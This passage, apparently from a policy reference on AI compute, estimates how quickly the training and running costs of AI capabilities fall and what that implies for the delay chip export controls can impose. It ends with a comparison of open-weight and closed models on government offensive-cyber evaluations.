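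Progress can be fast at small scale too. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun made training a tiny model 31 times faster in under two years. However, the contest measures time rather than operations, and part of the gain came from software that ran the chips more efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2's text prediction fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Perhaps large savings exist at small sizes as well, but developers who care about big models seldom look for them.

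| Estimate | Evidence | Period | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 231 language models, pre-training only | 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95 per cent) |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores, with k from 12 Llama models | Models up to 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× across three families |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each score | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (80 per cent), around an overall guess of 20× |
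| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, average efficiency | 2022–2025 | About 3.5× | At least 6× or 60× for the cheapest models |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Small experiments extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | Much lower in small runs |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Experiments of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× (one standard deviation) |
| Ho's judgement for Epoch AI | All evidence, all stages of training | February 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× (80 per cent) |

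### Missing and misleading data

Leading developers often keep their training compute secret, and Cunningham and colleagues regard the outside estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain. This especially distorts trend lines. OpenAI's o1 was probably the first model to reach Grok 3's level, and may well have used less compute, but Scher had no good compute figure for it. His line therefore starts with Grok 3, which used a lot of compute, and falls more steeply than it should.

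Underestimates of training compute also distort the trend more than overestimates do. The method always selects the model that used the least compute, so one underestimate can set the trend, while an overestimated model usually drops out unnoticed. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200× because of a couple of wrong database entries, which he then corrected.

Benchmark scores can make the fall in compute look faster than it is. Developers sometimes train their models to do well on particular tests, and test questions leak into training data over time, so newer models can match an older model's score without being as useful. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of the high estimates, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. The effect is probably larger for skills that developers target. When Mertens and colleagues repeated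 their analysis on difficult mathematics problems, the shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and models from the same developer differed far more in efficiency than they had on the general test.

The data on post-training are even worse. Ho found an informal figure of 3× a year from Anthropic, with no reasoning behind it, and an older estimate that a single post-training technique usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 5 to 30. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with about ten times more training compute, but they use more compute on each answer. Post-training has also become too important to ignore. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Counting only pre-training compute would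 omit all the compute used for such an improvement.

These estimates all measure text prediction or general benchmarks, and none isolates a dangerous capability. The results for mathematics suggest that the compute needed for particular skills can fall at quite different rates. Anyone who applies 3× or 10× a year to hacking or biological weapons is assuming that the compute needed for those skills falls at the average rate for a general benchmark.

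### Which rate applies to an actor under controls

Denial depends on catch-up progress at the budget of the actor the controls target. Historical averages may overstate this progress. A dangerous capability that first appears today appears in a Transformer with roughly the right balance of model size and training data, so a follower can't save compute by switching to a Transformer or correcting that balance. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a steady gain relative to a fixed old algorithm does not guarantee any gain relative to current models.

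Copying a stronger model through distillation reduces the training compute a follower needs. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. Such comparisons leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. That is a flaw when measuring how fast the field is advancing, but it is correct when assessing whether chip controls can keep a capability out of reach, because the follower doesn't have to train the stronger model. Distillation does little for whoever has the best model, but that doesn't matter here, since an actor who wants a fixed capability only has to match an existing model.

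This is a good reason to treat 3× as too low for a capable follower. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate of 6× leaves out distilled models, though Scher reports that including them changed the result little. In Mertens and colleagues' data, Microsoft is about 60 times as compute-efficient as small developers, possibly in part because it relied on synthetic data for its small Phi models. A follower can close a gap quickly even at large scale. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute that Meta had used for Llama 3, the next best open model. V3 came out five months after the largest Llama 3 model. Some of that reduction reflects how much compute Meta had used, but a government trying to keep someone from reaching V3's level of ability would still have faced the tenfold drop.

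Progress is slower with little compute, at least if scale-dependent gains are as important as Gundlach and colleagues think. As the compute needed for a capability falls, smaller runs can reach it, and improvements that mainly benefit large runs help less. An actor with few chips would also struggle to discover such improvements, since they show little benefit in small tests.

The compute needed also depends on the developer's skill. The fastest estimates track whichever developer used compute most efficiently, and a criminal group is unlikely to be that developer. In Mertens and colleagues' data, all ten major developers get more out of their compute than the average small one. Even within a single company, after adjusting for release date, a model near the top of the range is 41 times as compute-efficient as one near the bottom. For a group with a few dozen chips and no experience, a gap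 of that size could outweigh a year or more of progress at Ho's central rate.

The catch-up estimates best describe a government laboratory or large company. It may be unable to buy new chips, but it has thousands of old ones, good engineers, published methods and often some access to stronger models' answers. For such an actor, Ho's 10× a year is a reasonable central figure, but the evidence doesn't justify a range much narrower than his 2× to 50×. For a small group that trains a model from scratch, without a stronger one to copy, the experiments on small models suggest a rate closer to 1.5× to 3× a year, though little evidence rules out a faster rate if enough people work on improving small models.

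## How much hardware does it take to run a capability once it exists?

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett gives this as a reason he would rather governments stopped developers from training a dangerous model than tried to contain it later. Containment would mean monitoring every small cluster that could run the model and finding every copy of it. Copies are easy to store because the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

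Training needs so much more hardware because the model processes far more text. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter and running takes about two. Most of the difference comes from the number of tokens, since developers train on trillions and a long answer has a few thousand. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to NVIDIA (2026), so each token it writes takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Ten thousand H200s can perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is enough for about 170 trillion tokens. Someone who needed a hundred million tokens would use less than a millionth of that compute.

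Memory, rather than arithmetic, is usually the limit on running a single copy of a model. A GPU is fast only when the model's parameters are in its own memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes. Rounding each parameter to about four bits, which is called quantisation, reduces that to roughly half a terabyte, usually with a small loss of quality.

### How fast running costs fall

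Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a trend to the models that reached the score at a lower price per token than any earlier model. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. Matching GPT-4 Turbo on a set of mathematics problems cost $15 per million tokens in November 2023. Thirteen months later, Microsoft's Phi 4 did better for 12 cents per million. The steepest trends all began after January 2024, and the median was 200-fold a year using only data from after that date. Cottier and colleagues were unsure whether prices would keep falling this fast.

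Price per token can mislead because newer models often write many more tokens to answer the same question. Cottier and colleagues left out reasoning models for this reason. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplies price by the number of tokens used to get the cost of running a whole test. Among the models that offered the best scores for the money, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5× a year on science questions and 12× a year on competition mathematics between April 2024 and late 2025. The estimate for software engineering was also about 5× a year, but it was based on so few models that the data were also consistent with no fall.

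*The Price of Progress* then tries to separate the effect of better software from other causes of falling prices. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Among these models, the cost fell about 4.6× a year on science and 4.7× on mathematics. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 1.4× a year, which leaves a little over 3× a year for more efficient software.

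This lower figure applies to someone who can't buy newer chips, because price wars and better hardware don't help them run models on the chips they already own. It assumes they choose efficient models. Across all the open-weight models in the sample, the cost of reaching a given science score fell only 1.2× a year, before adjusting for hardware improvements. But scores and prices are public, so the efficient models are not hard to find.

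Much of the spread between 3× and 900× comes from these choices about what to count. The rate also depends heavily on the score level. *The Price of Progress* found a fall of 31× a year for the highest range of science scores and 1.7× for the lowest. A likely reason is that the first model to reach a high score is often large and inefficient, which leaves room for big savings. By the time a score is easy to reach, developers have already made most of them.

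Two market studies found that the best AI models stay expensive while the price of a given level of ability falls quickly, which helps explain why AI can seem to get cheaper and more expensive at once. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models. It found that the quality-adjusted price fell about 70 per cent a year, or 3.3×. Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model, so nearly all of the fall came from new models that did the same work for less. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years, while the price of flagship models shows almost no trend.

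### Why smaller models catch up

The number of parameters needed for a given score matters more for hardware than the price does, because it determines how much memory a model takes up. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this with "capability density", the estimated number of parameters a standard reference model would need to match a given model, divided by that model's actual number of parameters. Among open models, density doubled about every three months, so the number of parameters needed for a given score halved in the same time.

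Phi 4, a model with about 15 billion parameters, came out in December 2024. In Epoch AI's table of scores, it beat Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model from February 2024, on two tests of science and general knowledge. But Opus was still clearly ahead on LM Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers.

Developers use extra training compute to make small models more capable. Besides distilling larger models into small ones, they train small models on far more data than would be efficient if they didn't also have to count the cost of running them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that recent models are trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as a 2022 rule for efficient training suggests.

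Some knowledge does not fit into a smaller model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on up to 1,400 questions, many of them about obscure facts such as the year a particular museum was founded. A model can't work out such a fact by reasoning, so it has to store it, and models store only about two to four bits per parameter. If the density trend applied to facts, accuracy at a given size would have risen by 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A small model may therefore fail at a task that depends on recalling rare facts. Users can often get around this by giving the model documents or a search engine, but then the user or the model has to know what to look for.

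There is also a mathematical reason to expect people who only run models to catch up faster than people who train them. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from the fact that an efficient training run uses data in proportion to the number of parameters, N. Training compute, C, is proportional to parameters times data, so

C ∝ N²

If running costs fall tenfold, someone with a fixed budget can run a model ten times as large, which takes 100 times as much compute to train. If training costs fall tenfold instead, a fixed training budget buys only ten times as much training compute. The advantage from lower running costs ends once the user can afford to run the best model there is, and it depends on somebody else training the larger models and making them available.

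### From the frontier to a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long frontier performance takes to reach a single consumer graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It compared performance trends for the best models of any kind and the best open-weight models that fit on the card. The average lag was about seven months on each of two tests of science and general knowledge, six months on an index that combines several tests, and twelve months on LM Arena.

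Epoch AI added up three uses of memory to decide which models fit on a card with 32 GB. At about four bits per parameter, the weights take 0.54 bytes each. The model also needs about 7 GB to keep track of 8,000 tokens of text, and other software takes about 2 GB. That leaves room for roughly 40 billion parameters. But reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which raises the 7 GB to about 16 GB and leaves room for only about 25 billion. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

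Epoch AI's latest estimate for consumer cards, a lag of six to twelve months, was more than a year old by late November 2026. Some later evidence comes from laptops. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, the most that Apple offered throughout the period. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis rose from 10 to 47. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 57 according to Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company. The index changes between versions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that consumer hardware has not fallen hopelessly behind.

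### Why the best models may still need a server

The leading open-weight models have grown far beyond what a gaming card can hold. The largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters in 2024. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released on 27 July 2026 according to SemiAnalysis, has 2.8 trillion. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses less than 4 per cent of its parameters for any one token, but the set it uses changes from token to token, so all of them have to be quickly accessible. Thunder Compute puts the memory it needs at about 1.56 terabytes even at four bits per parameter, which is as much as 49 RTX 5090 gaming cards have in total.

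These open-weight models are the closest to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed model. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, has 1.1 trillion parameters and was 177 days behind. Anyone who wants to run a new capability within a few months of its first appearance will probably need a server, because a single gaming card can't run it until a developer fits it into a much smaller model.

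Hard tasks can also require very long runs. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell, but the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose because developers kept moving to larger models that reason for longer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that an open-weight model needed about $1,000 of computing for each successful attack in a hacking test. Weak hardware makes such runs slow, though not necessarily impossible. A home computer generating 100 tokens a second would finish a 50-million-token task in about six days.

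### What a server costs to rent

Kimi K2.6, K3's predecessor, has a trillion parameters, which take up about 540 GB at Epoch AI's figure of 0.54 bytes per parameter. ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6* recommends about eight H100s with 80 GB each, or 640 GB, which leaves about 100 GB for the text the model is working on. Thunder Compute advertises hardware for this model from $1.09 an hour. The company doesn't make clear whether that is the price of one GPU or a whole server, but one GPU is much more plausible. Eight would then cost $8.72 an hour, or about $210 a day. The eight H100s that Andrej Karpathy rented in January 2026 to retrain GPT-2 cost about $24 an hour, or $580 a day.

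K3 needs more hardware. Twenty-four H100s have 1.92 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights and a fair amount of text. At the same two prices, they would cost about $630 to $1,750 a day. H100s can't calculate directly in K3's four-bit format, so they would have to convert the numbers as they go and would run it less efficiently than newer chips. One server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s, which have 288 GB each, would also have enough memory.

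| Model | Memory for weights | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion parameters | About 22 GB | One RTX 5090 | Under $2,500 to buy |
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | About 540 GB | Eight H100s | $210 to $580 a day |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | About 1.56 TB | 24 H100s | $630 to $1,750 a day |

A small company or a moderately successful criminal group could afford any of these. Either could instead pay a hosting company $3 for every million tokens K3 reads and $15 for every million it writes. The host could then watch for misuse, so criminals have a good reason to prefer a private server.

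### What controls on large shipments can see

The November 2026 rule on rented chips sets a threshold equivalent to roughly 750 H200s. An H100 is as fast as an H200 by the rule's measure, so the eight H100s that can run K2.6 are about 1 per cent of the threshold, and the 24 that can run K3 are about 3 per cent. A threshold low enough to cover systems that small would also cover the ordinary computing of universities, hospitals and thousands of small firms.

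Processing speed is also a poor guide to what a chip can run. An H200 has 141 GB of memory and an H100 has 80 GB, so eight H200s can hold two copies of K2.6's weights, while eight H100s can hold only one. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× on an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A regulator who counted only operations would have missed much of that growth.

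Stopping new shipments would not remove the chips already abroad. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China. That is far more than it takes to run one copy of K3, though serving millions of users takes much more computing power than running a single copy.

Controls that count or license large chip shipments can delay access to a given capability mainly while users still have to train a model that has it. Once such a model's weights are public or stolen, someone with a few thousand dollars can rent enough hardware to run it for several days, and no single order is large enough to stand out.

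## How much delay does a chip control buy?

While no public model has a given capability, an actor who wants it has to train a model of its own. An actor with too few chips can still get there by waiting, because the compute requirement keeps falling until it meets the actor's budget. Let C be the compute that the capability takes when it first appears, B the compute that the actor can put into a training run, and g the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years the requirement is C/gᵗ. It equals B when

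t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

This formula, and every wait calculated from it below, is this reference's own arithmetic rather than a published estimate.

Suppose a leading laboratory first reaches a capability by running ten thousand H200s for 100 days, and a government laboratory elsewhere has a hundred H200s, one hundredth as many. If the compute required falls 3× a year, the older estimate for pre-training alone, the government laboratory can train an equivalent model after 4.2 years. At 10× a year, Anson Ho's central judgement in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it can do so after 2.0 years. At 60× a year, the highest average that MIRI found for catch-up progress, the delay is 1.1 years.

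| Gap between C and B | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 10× a year | Wait at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

### What a tenfold cut adds

A control that divides the actor's compute by k widens the gap from C/B to kC/B. The logarithm turns that multiplication into an addition, so the wait grows by

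ln(k) / ln(g)

The added delay doesn't depend on C or B, so it is the same for every capability. A tenfold cut in an actor's compute adds about 2.1 years at 3× a year, 1.0 at 10× and 0.6 at 60×. The cut adds less delay if the actor already had more compute than it needed. For example, an actor with five times the compute it needed would have half of what it needs after a tenfold cut, and at 10× a year it would make up the shortfall in less than four months.

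To delay a capability by T years, a control has to cut a developer's compute by a factor of gᵀ, where g is the factor by which the compute needed for that capability falls each year. A five-year delay requires a 243-fold cut if g is 3 and a 100,000-fold cut if g is 10. The larger cut would leave a company that had 100,000 chips with one. Each extra year of delay multiplies the required cut by g again, so tightening a control that already works fairly well adds little delay.

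The delay depends much more on g than on k. Over Ho's 80 per cent range for g, 2× to 50×, the delay from a tenfold cut in compute falls from 3.3 years to seven months. If the control cuts compute only fivefold, the delay is 30 per cent shorter, whatever g is.

The controls on China have probably created less than a tenfold gap in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. But these companies have far less money than Anthropic, so they would have spent less even without the controls.

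### When the actor's compute grows

The formula so far holds the actor's compute fixed, but most actors keep buying chips. If compute grows by a factor of h each year, B becomes Bhᵗ and the wait becomes

t = ln(C/B) / ln(gh)

The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An actor whose compute grew that fast would close a hundredfold gap in 2.3 years instead of 4.2 if g were 3, and in 1.4 years instead of 2.0 if g were 10.

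A control that stopped this growth altogether would restore the longer waits, adding 1.9 years at 3× but only about seven months at 10×. Unlike a one-off cut, it adds more delay for more demanding capabilities, because the actor loses more growth the longer it has to wait. For a thousandfold gap at 10×, it would add ten months.

A strict control might both cut an actor's compute and stop it from growing. Suppose that without the control, an actor would have a tenth of the compute it needs and increase it 2.5× a year, while with the control it has a hundredth and no growth. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, the control lengthens the actor's wait from about nine months to two years. If it falls 3× a year, the wait goes from just over a year to just over four. Real controls are likely to do less, because the target can smuggle chips, rent them or make its own.

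A control on shipments directly affects B and h, but not g. When someone publishes a better way to train models, the compute requirement falls for restricted laboratories too. But if a chip shortage slowed the research, g would fall, and the control could cause a much longer delay than calculated. Cutting g from 10 to 5 would add about ten months to the time needed to close a hundredfold gap, as much as a sevenfold cut in the actor's compute.

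### Can a shortage of chips slow the falling requirement?

Peter Barnett tried to answer this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) by estimating how much compute past discoveries had taken. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he went back to the research that introduced it and estimated, where he could, the total operations in the published experiments and the speed of the hardware the researchers used.

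The number of operations an experiment takes can be a poor guide to the hardware it needs. The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s. By contrast, ZeRO, a way to spread a model's memory over many chips, took almost no operations to validate because it leaves the mathematics of training unchanged, but its developers needed a large cluster to show that it worked. A quarter of the 36 innovations used negligible compute when measured in operations.

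Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under caps on total operations or on the hardware a researcher could own. Capping operations at the number used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of them, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which probably already have enough hardware for the experiments.

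The figure for eight H100s is less certain than it looks, because the catalogue gives a hardware speed for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Thirteen of those 23 fit under the cap. Most of the innovations without a hardware speed were demanding, and the experiments for six of them would have taken eight H100s more than a year. But one used almost no compute, and three would have taken less than six weeks. Counting those four as possible gives 17 out of 36, which is still about half.

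Counting innovations equally is a bigger weakness, since some matter far more than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer, which would have been possible under either cap. The second-largest contributor, the 2022 correction to the balance of model size and data, took about 10²³ FLOP to establish and would have exceeded both caps. This seems to strengthen Barnett's conclusion, because the most valuable discovery in the catalogue was among those that needed the least compute.

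However, improvements that help mainly in large runs are hard to spot in small ones, and Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. But the researchers he studied mostly had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they could have run smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones sooner.

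Innovation also requires more and more compute. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5× a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1× a year. If these trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and a thousand H100s, which could perform that many operations in about a month. A rival state or a company like DeepSeek has far more chips than that, but most universities and criminal groups don't.

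An export control is also a much weaker limit than the caps in Barnett's study, which would have applied to every researcher. Laboratories outside the target country can still experiment and publish. Even if the control stopped all research in China, g would fall only by China's contribution. It would fall much further only if the leading developers kept their methods secret.

### What secrecy and small budgets do to g

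Secrecy could make the delay much longer. Mertens and colleagues found that company-specific methods contributed about as much as shared progress to the 50-fold fall in the compute needed for a modest score. If an actor got only the shared half, on a logarithmic scale, the compute it needed would fall by about 3.2× a year instead of, say, 10×. The actor would wait twice as long for a given capability, and any cut in its compute would cause twice the delay.

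*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says that secret progress could substantially slow developers with small budgets, but in its model they still catch up eventually unless shared progress stops completely. The delay could be long enough for a government that only needs to get through the next few years, but secrets tend not to last. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

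The formula also assumes that g stays constant as the requirement falls from C to B. If improvements save less compute in small runs, the requirement will fall more slowly as it approaches a small budget. Suppose it falls 10× in the first year and 3× a year after that. The second tenfold drop then takes 2.1 years, so a hundredfold gap takes 3.1 years to close instead of 2.0. At the slower rate, a tenfold cut in the actor's compute would also add 2.1 years of delay rather than one.

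Some experiments support a slower rate for small budgets. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at two sizes and compared two groups of techniques. The techniques they expected to help at any size together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The techniques they expected to help mainly large models made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect as size increased. They conclude that hardware restrictions can't prevent all progress, but may hold back the techniques behind the largest advances.

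Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help a developer only up to a ceiling set by its compute, so a developer whose compute stopped growing would eventually stop improving. The formula would then fail completely, because a control that froze an actor's compute could permanently keep a demanding capability out of its reach. But they also suggest that recent algorithms may favour large runs because developers expected runs to keep growing. Under a lasting shortage, researchers might invent methods that make better use of small runs. That is plausible, and it means that past rates of progress at small compute budgets could underestimate how fast an actor restricted to such a budget would improve.

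### Experiments, copying and published weights

B is only the part of an actor's compute that can go into the final training run. Developers spend most of their research budget on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024. Its estimates for two Chinese companies, based on stock-market filings, are 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai. An analyst who mistook the whole research budget for B would underestimate the wait by eight to twelve months at 10× a year.

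This affects the total wait more than it affects the delay a control adds. If the control reduces experiments and final runs by the same factor, the added delay, ln(k)/ln(g), stays the same. The shares are also of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of operations than of spending.

A follower might not need all those experiments, since it can learn from the leader which ideas work. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share does not. Denain and Wu consider this evidence weak because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that instantly understood a rival's methods would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Those three months would add little to a four-year delay but a lot to a seven-month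 one.

Distillation shortens the wait by reducing C. If it cuts the compute needed fivefold, it cancels a fivefold chip control. Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold reduction for general ability, though probably less than tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for narrow skills. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller Qwen models, they needed several times less pre-training compute for a given score on a set of science questions, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. A fixed dangerous capability may be narrow in the same way, which would make it easier to copy than to reach from scratch. Some estimates of catch-up progress already include distilled models, so dividing C by five and also using a high g could count the same reduction twice.

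The remaining assumption is that the actor has to train anything at all. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the several ways to obtain a capability, including theft, distillation, access through intermediaries and foreign releases as well as independent development. The actor gets it by whichever works first. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding in any month, independent of the others, the expected wait is

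E(T) = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

where each λ is the rate for one route, in successes per year.

Suppose that training would take an actor two years on average and the other routes together would take one. The rates are 0.5 and 1 per year, and the expected wait is eight months. If a chip control doubles the training time to four years, the expected wait rises to less than ten months. The control adds two years to training but delays the actor by about seven weeks. These numbers are invented, and a constant chance of success describes theft better than training, which gets easier every year. But when other routes are open, a control on one route will usually cause less delay than the training formula suggests.

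Once someone publishes a model's weights, anyone who can run the model can skip the training wait. For a criminal group, the relevant wait is therefore usually that of the first developer willing to publish a model with the capability, rather than B. If that developer is a Chinese company with a tenth of the compute it needs, chip controls may have delayed the criminals by delaying the company. The controls on China cause no delay if the developer is an American company.

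### How a 2024 forecast has held up

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024) forecasts how long export controls would delay a restricted actor. Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), assumed that better algorithms would keep halving the compute needed for a given capability every 8.4 months, and that the performance per dollar of AI chips would double every 2.1 years. He wrote that, on those trends, the cost of training a model at any given level would fall by a factor of roughly 1,000 in five years. The two rates multiply to about 3.7× a year, or 740× in five years.

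Scharre then considered an actor that could get no chips better than those of 2020, the year of Nvidia's A100. The leaders' newer chips would give them more computing for the same money each year. By 2024 the restricted actor would pay nearly four times as much as the leaders for a frontier model, and by 2027 about ten times as much. But algorithms would keep improving for everyone, so the actor would reach any given capability only two to three years after the leaders. The delay formula gives a similar answer of 2.3 years when k is 10 and g is 2.7, Scharre's rate of improvement for algorithms.

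Two of his examples make the cost fall too fast. In one, the restricted actor's cost of matching a 2026 frontier model falls from over $10 billion to around $50 million in four years, and he attributes the whole fall to algorithms. At one halving every 8.4 months, the cost would fall 52-fold in four years, to about $190 million. The 200-fold fall in his example matches his rates for algorithms and chips combined, even though he assumes this actor gets no better chips. His example for a 2028 model has the same error. The forecast of two to three years doesn't depend on this error.

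Scharre's price forecast has held up fairly well where it can be checked. He estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $50 million in 2022, and projected that matching it in 2024 would cost $4 million with the latest chips, or $7 million through better algorithms alone. The final run of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume. V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks, so the cost of matching GPT-4 had probably fallen further than Scharre expected. Both the GPT-4 and V3 figures leave out earlier experiments.

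Scharre's projection that a GPT-4 equivalent would cost only $250,000 to train in 2026 is harder to confirm. Costs for the much smaller GPT-2 have fallen more slowly than his rates imply. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes Andrej Karpathy's calculation that the cost of training GPT-2 has fallen 600-fold since 2019, or about 2.5× a year. Retraining it cost $73 by January 2026, whereas Scharre's combined rate implies about $4. Scale-dependent progress would make costs fall more slowly for small models, so this doesn't show that his rate is wrong for larger ones.

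The forecast delay of two to three years looks too long. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI expected new frontier capabilities to be widely available within a year, and the lags since then, in cyber for example, have mostly been shorter. This may be partly because g was higher than Scharre assumed. At 10× a year, even his tenfold penalty would cause a delay of only one year. Developers have also distilled stronger models, and his projection doesn't include distillation.

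Scharre said that his figures assumed perfect enforcement and an unchanged limit on which chips China could buy, but such controls never existed. Chinese companies trained on H800s, rented newer chips abroad and, from 2026, could buy some H200s. On Scharre's hardware trend, an actor limited to chips from 2024, when the H200 began shipping, would face a penalty of about 2.7× in 2027 rather than 10×. At a g of 10, that is a delay of about five months. This is close to the lags that people now observe, but the match could easily be a coincidence because the calculation ignores how many chips each side has.

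## How long have offensive cyber capabilities stayed restricted?

Hacking provides the best available evidence of how long a dangerous capability stays restricted, because an attack on a test network either succeeds or fails, and government institutes have tried the same attacks with successive models. According to most estimates for 2026, a capability appears in an open-weight model four to seven months after it first appears in a closed one.

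The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of leading models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones.

Part of the study used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography, website flaws and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst, and eight were for experts with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, each of up to 2.5 million tokens. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched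 Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks with weaknesses for a model to find. A range called The Last Ones has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to plan and carry out the rest by itself. With 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. It matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier model for hacking.

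AISI used these results to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It is more confident in the results from narrow tasks than in those from cyber ranges, because it has many more narrow tasks.

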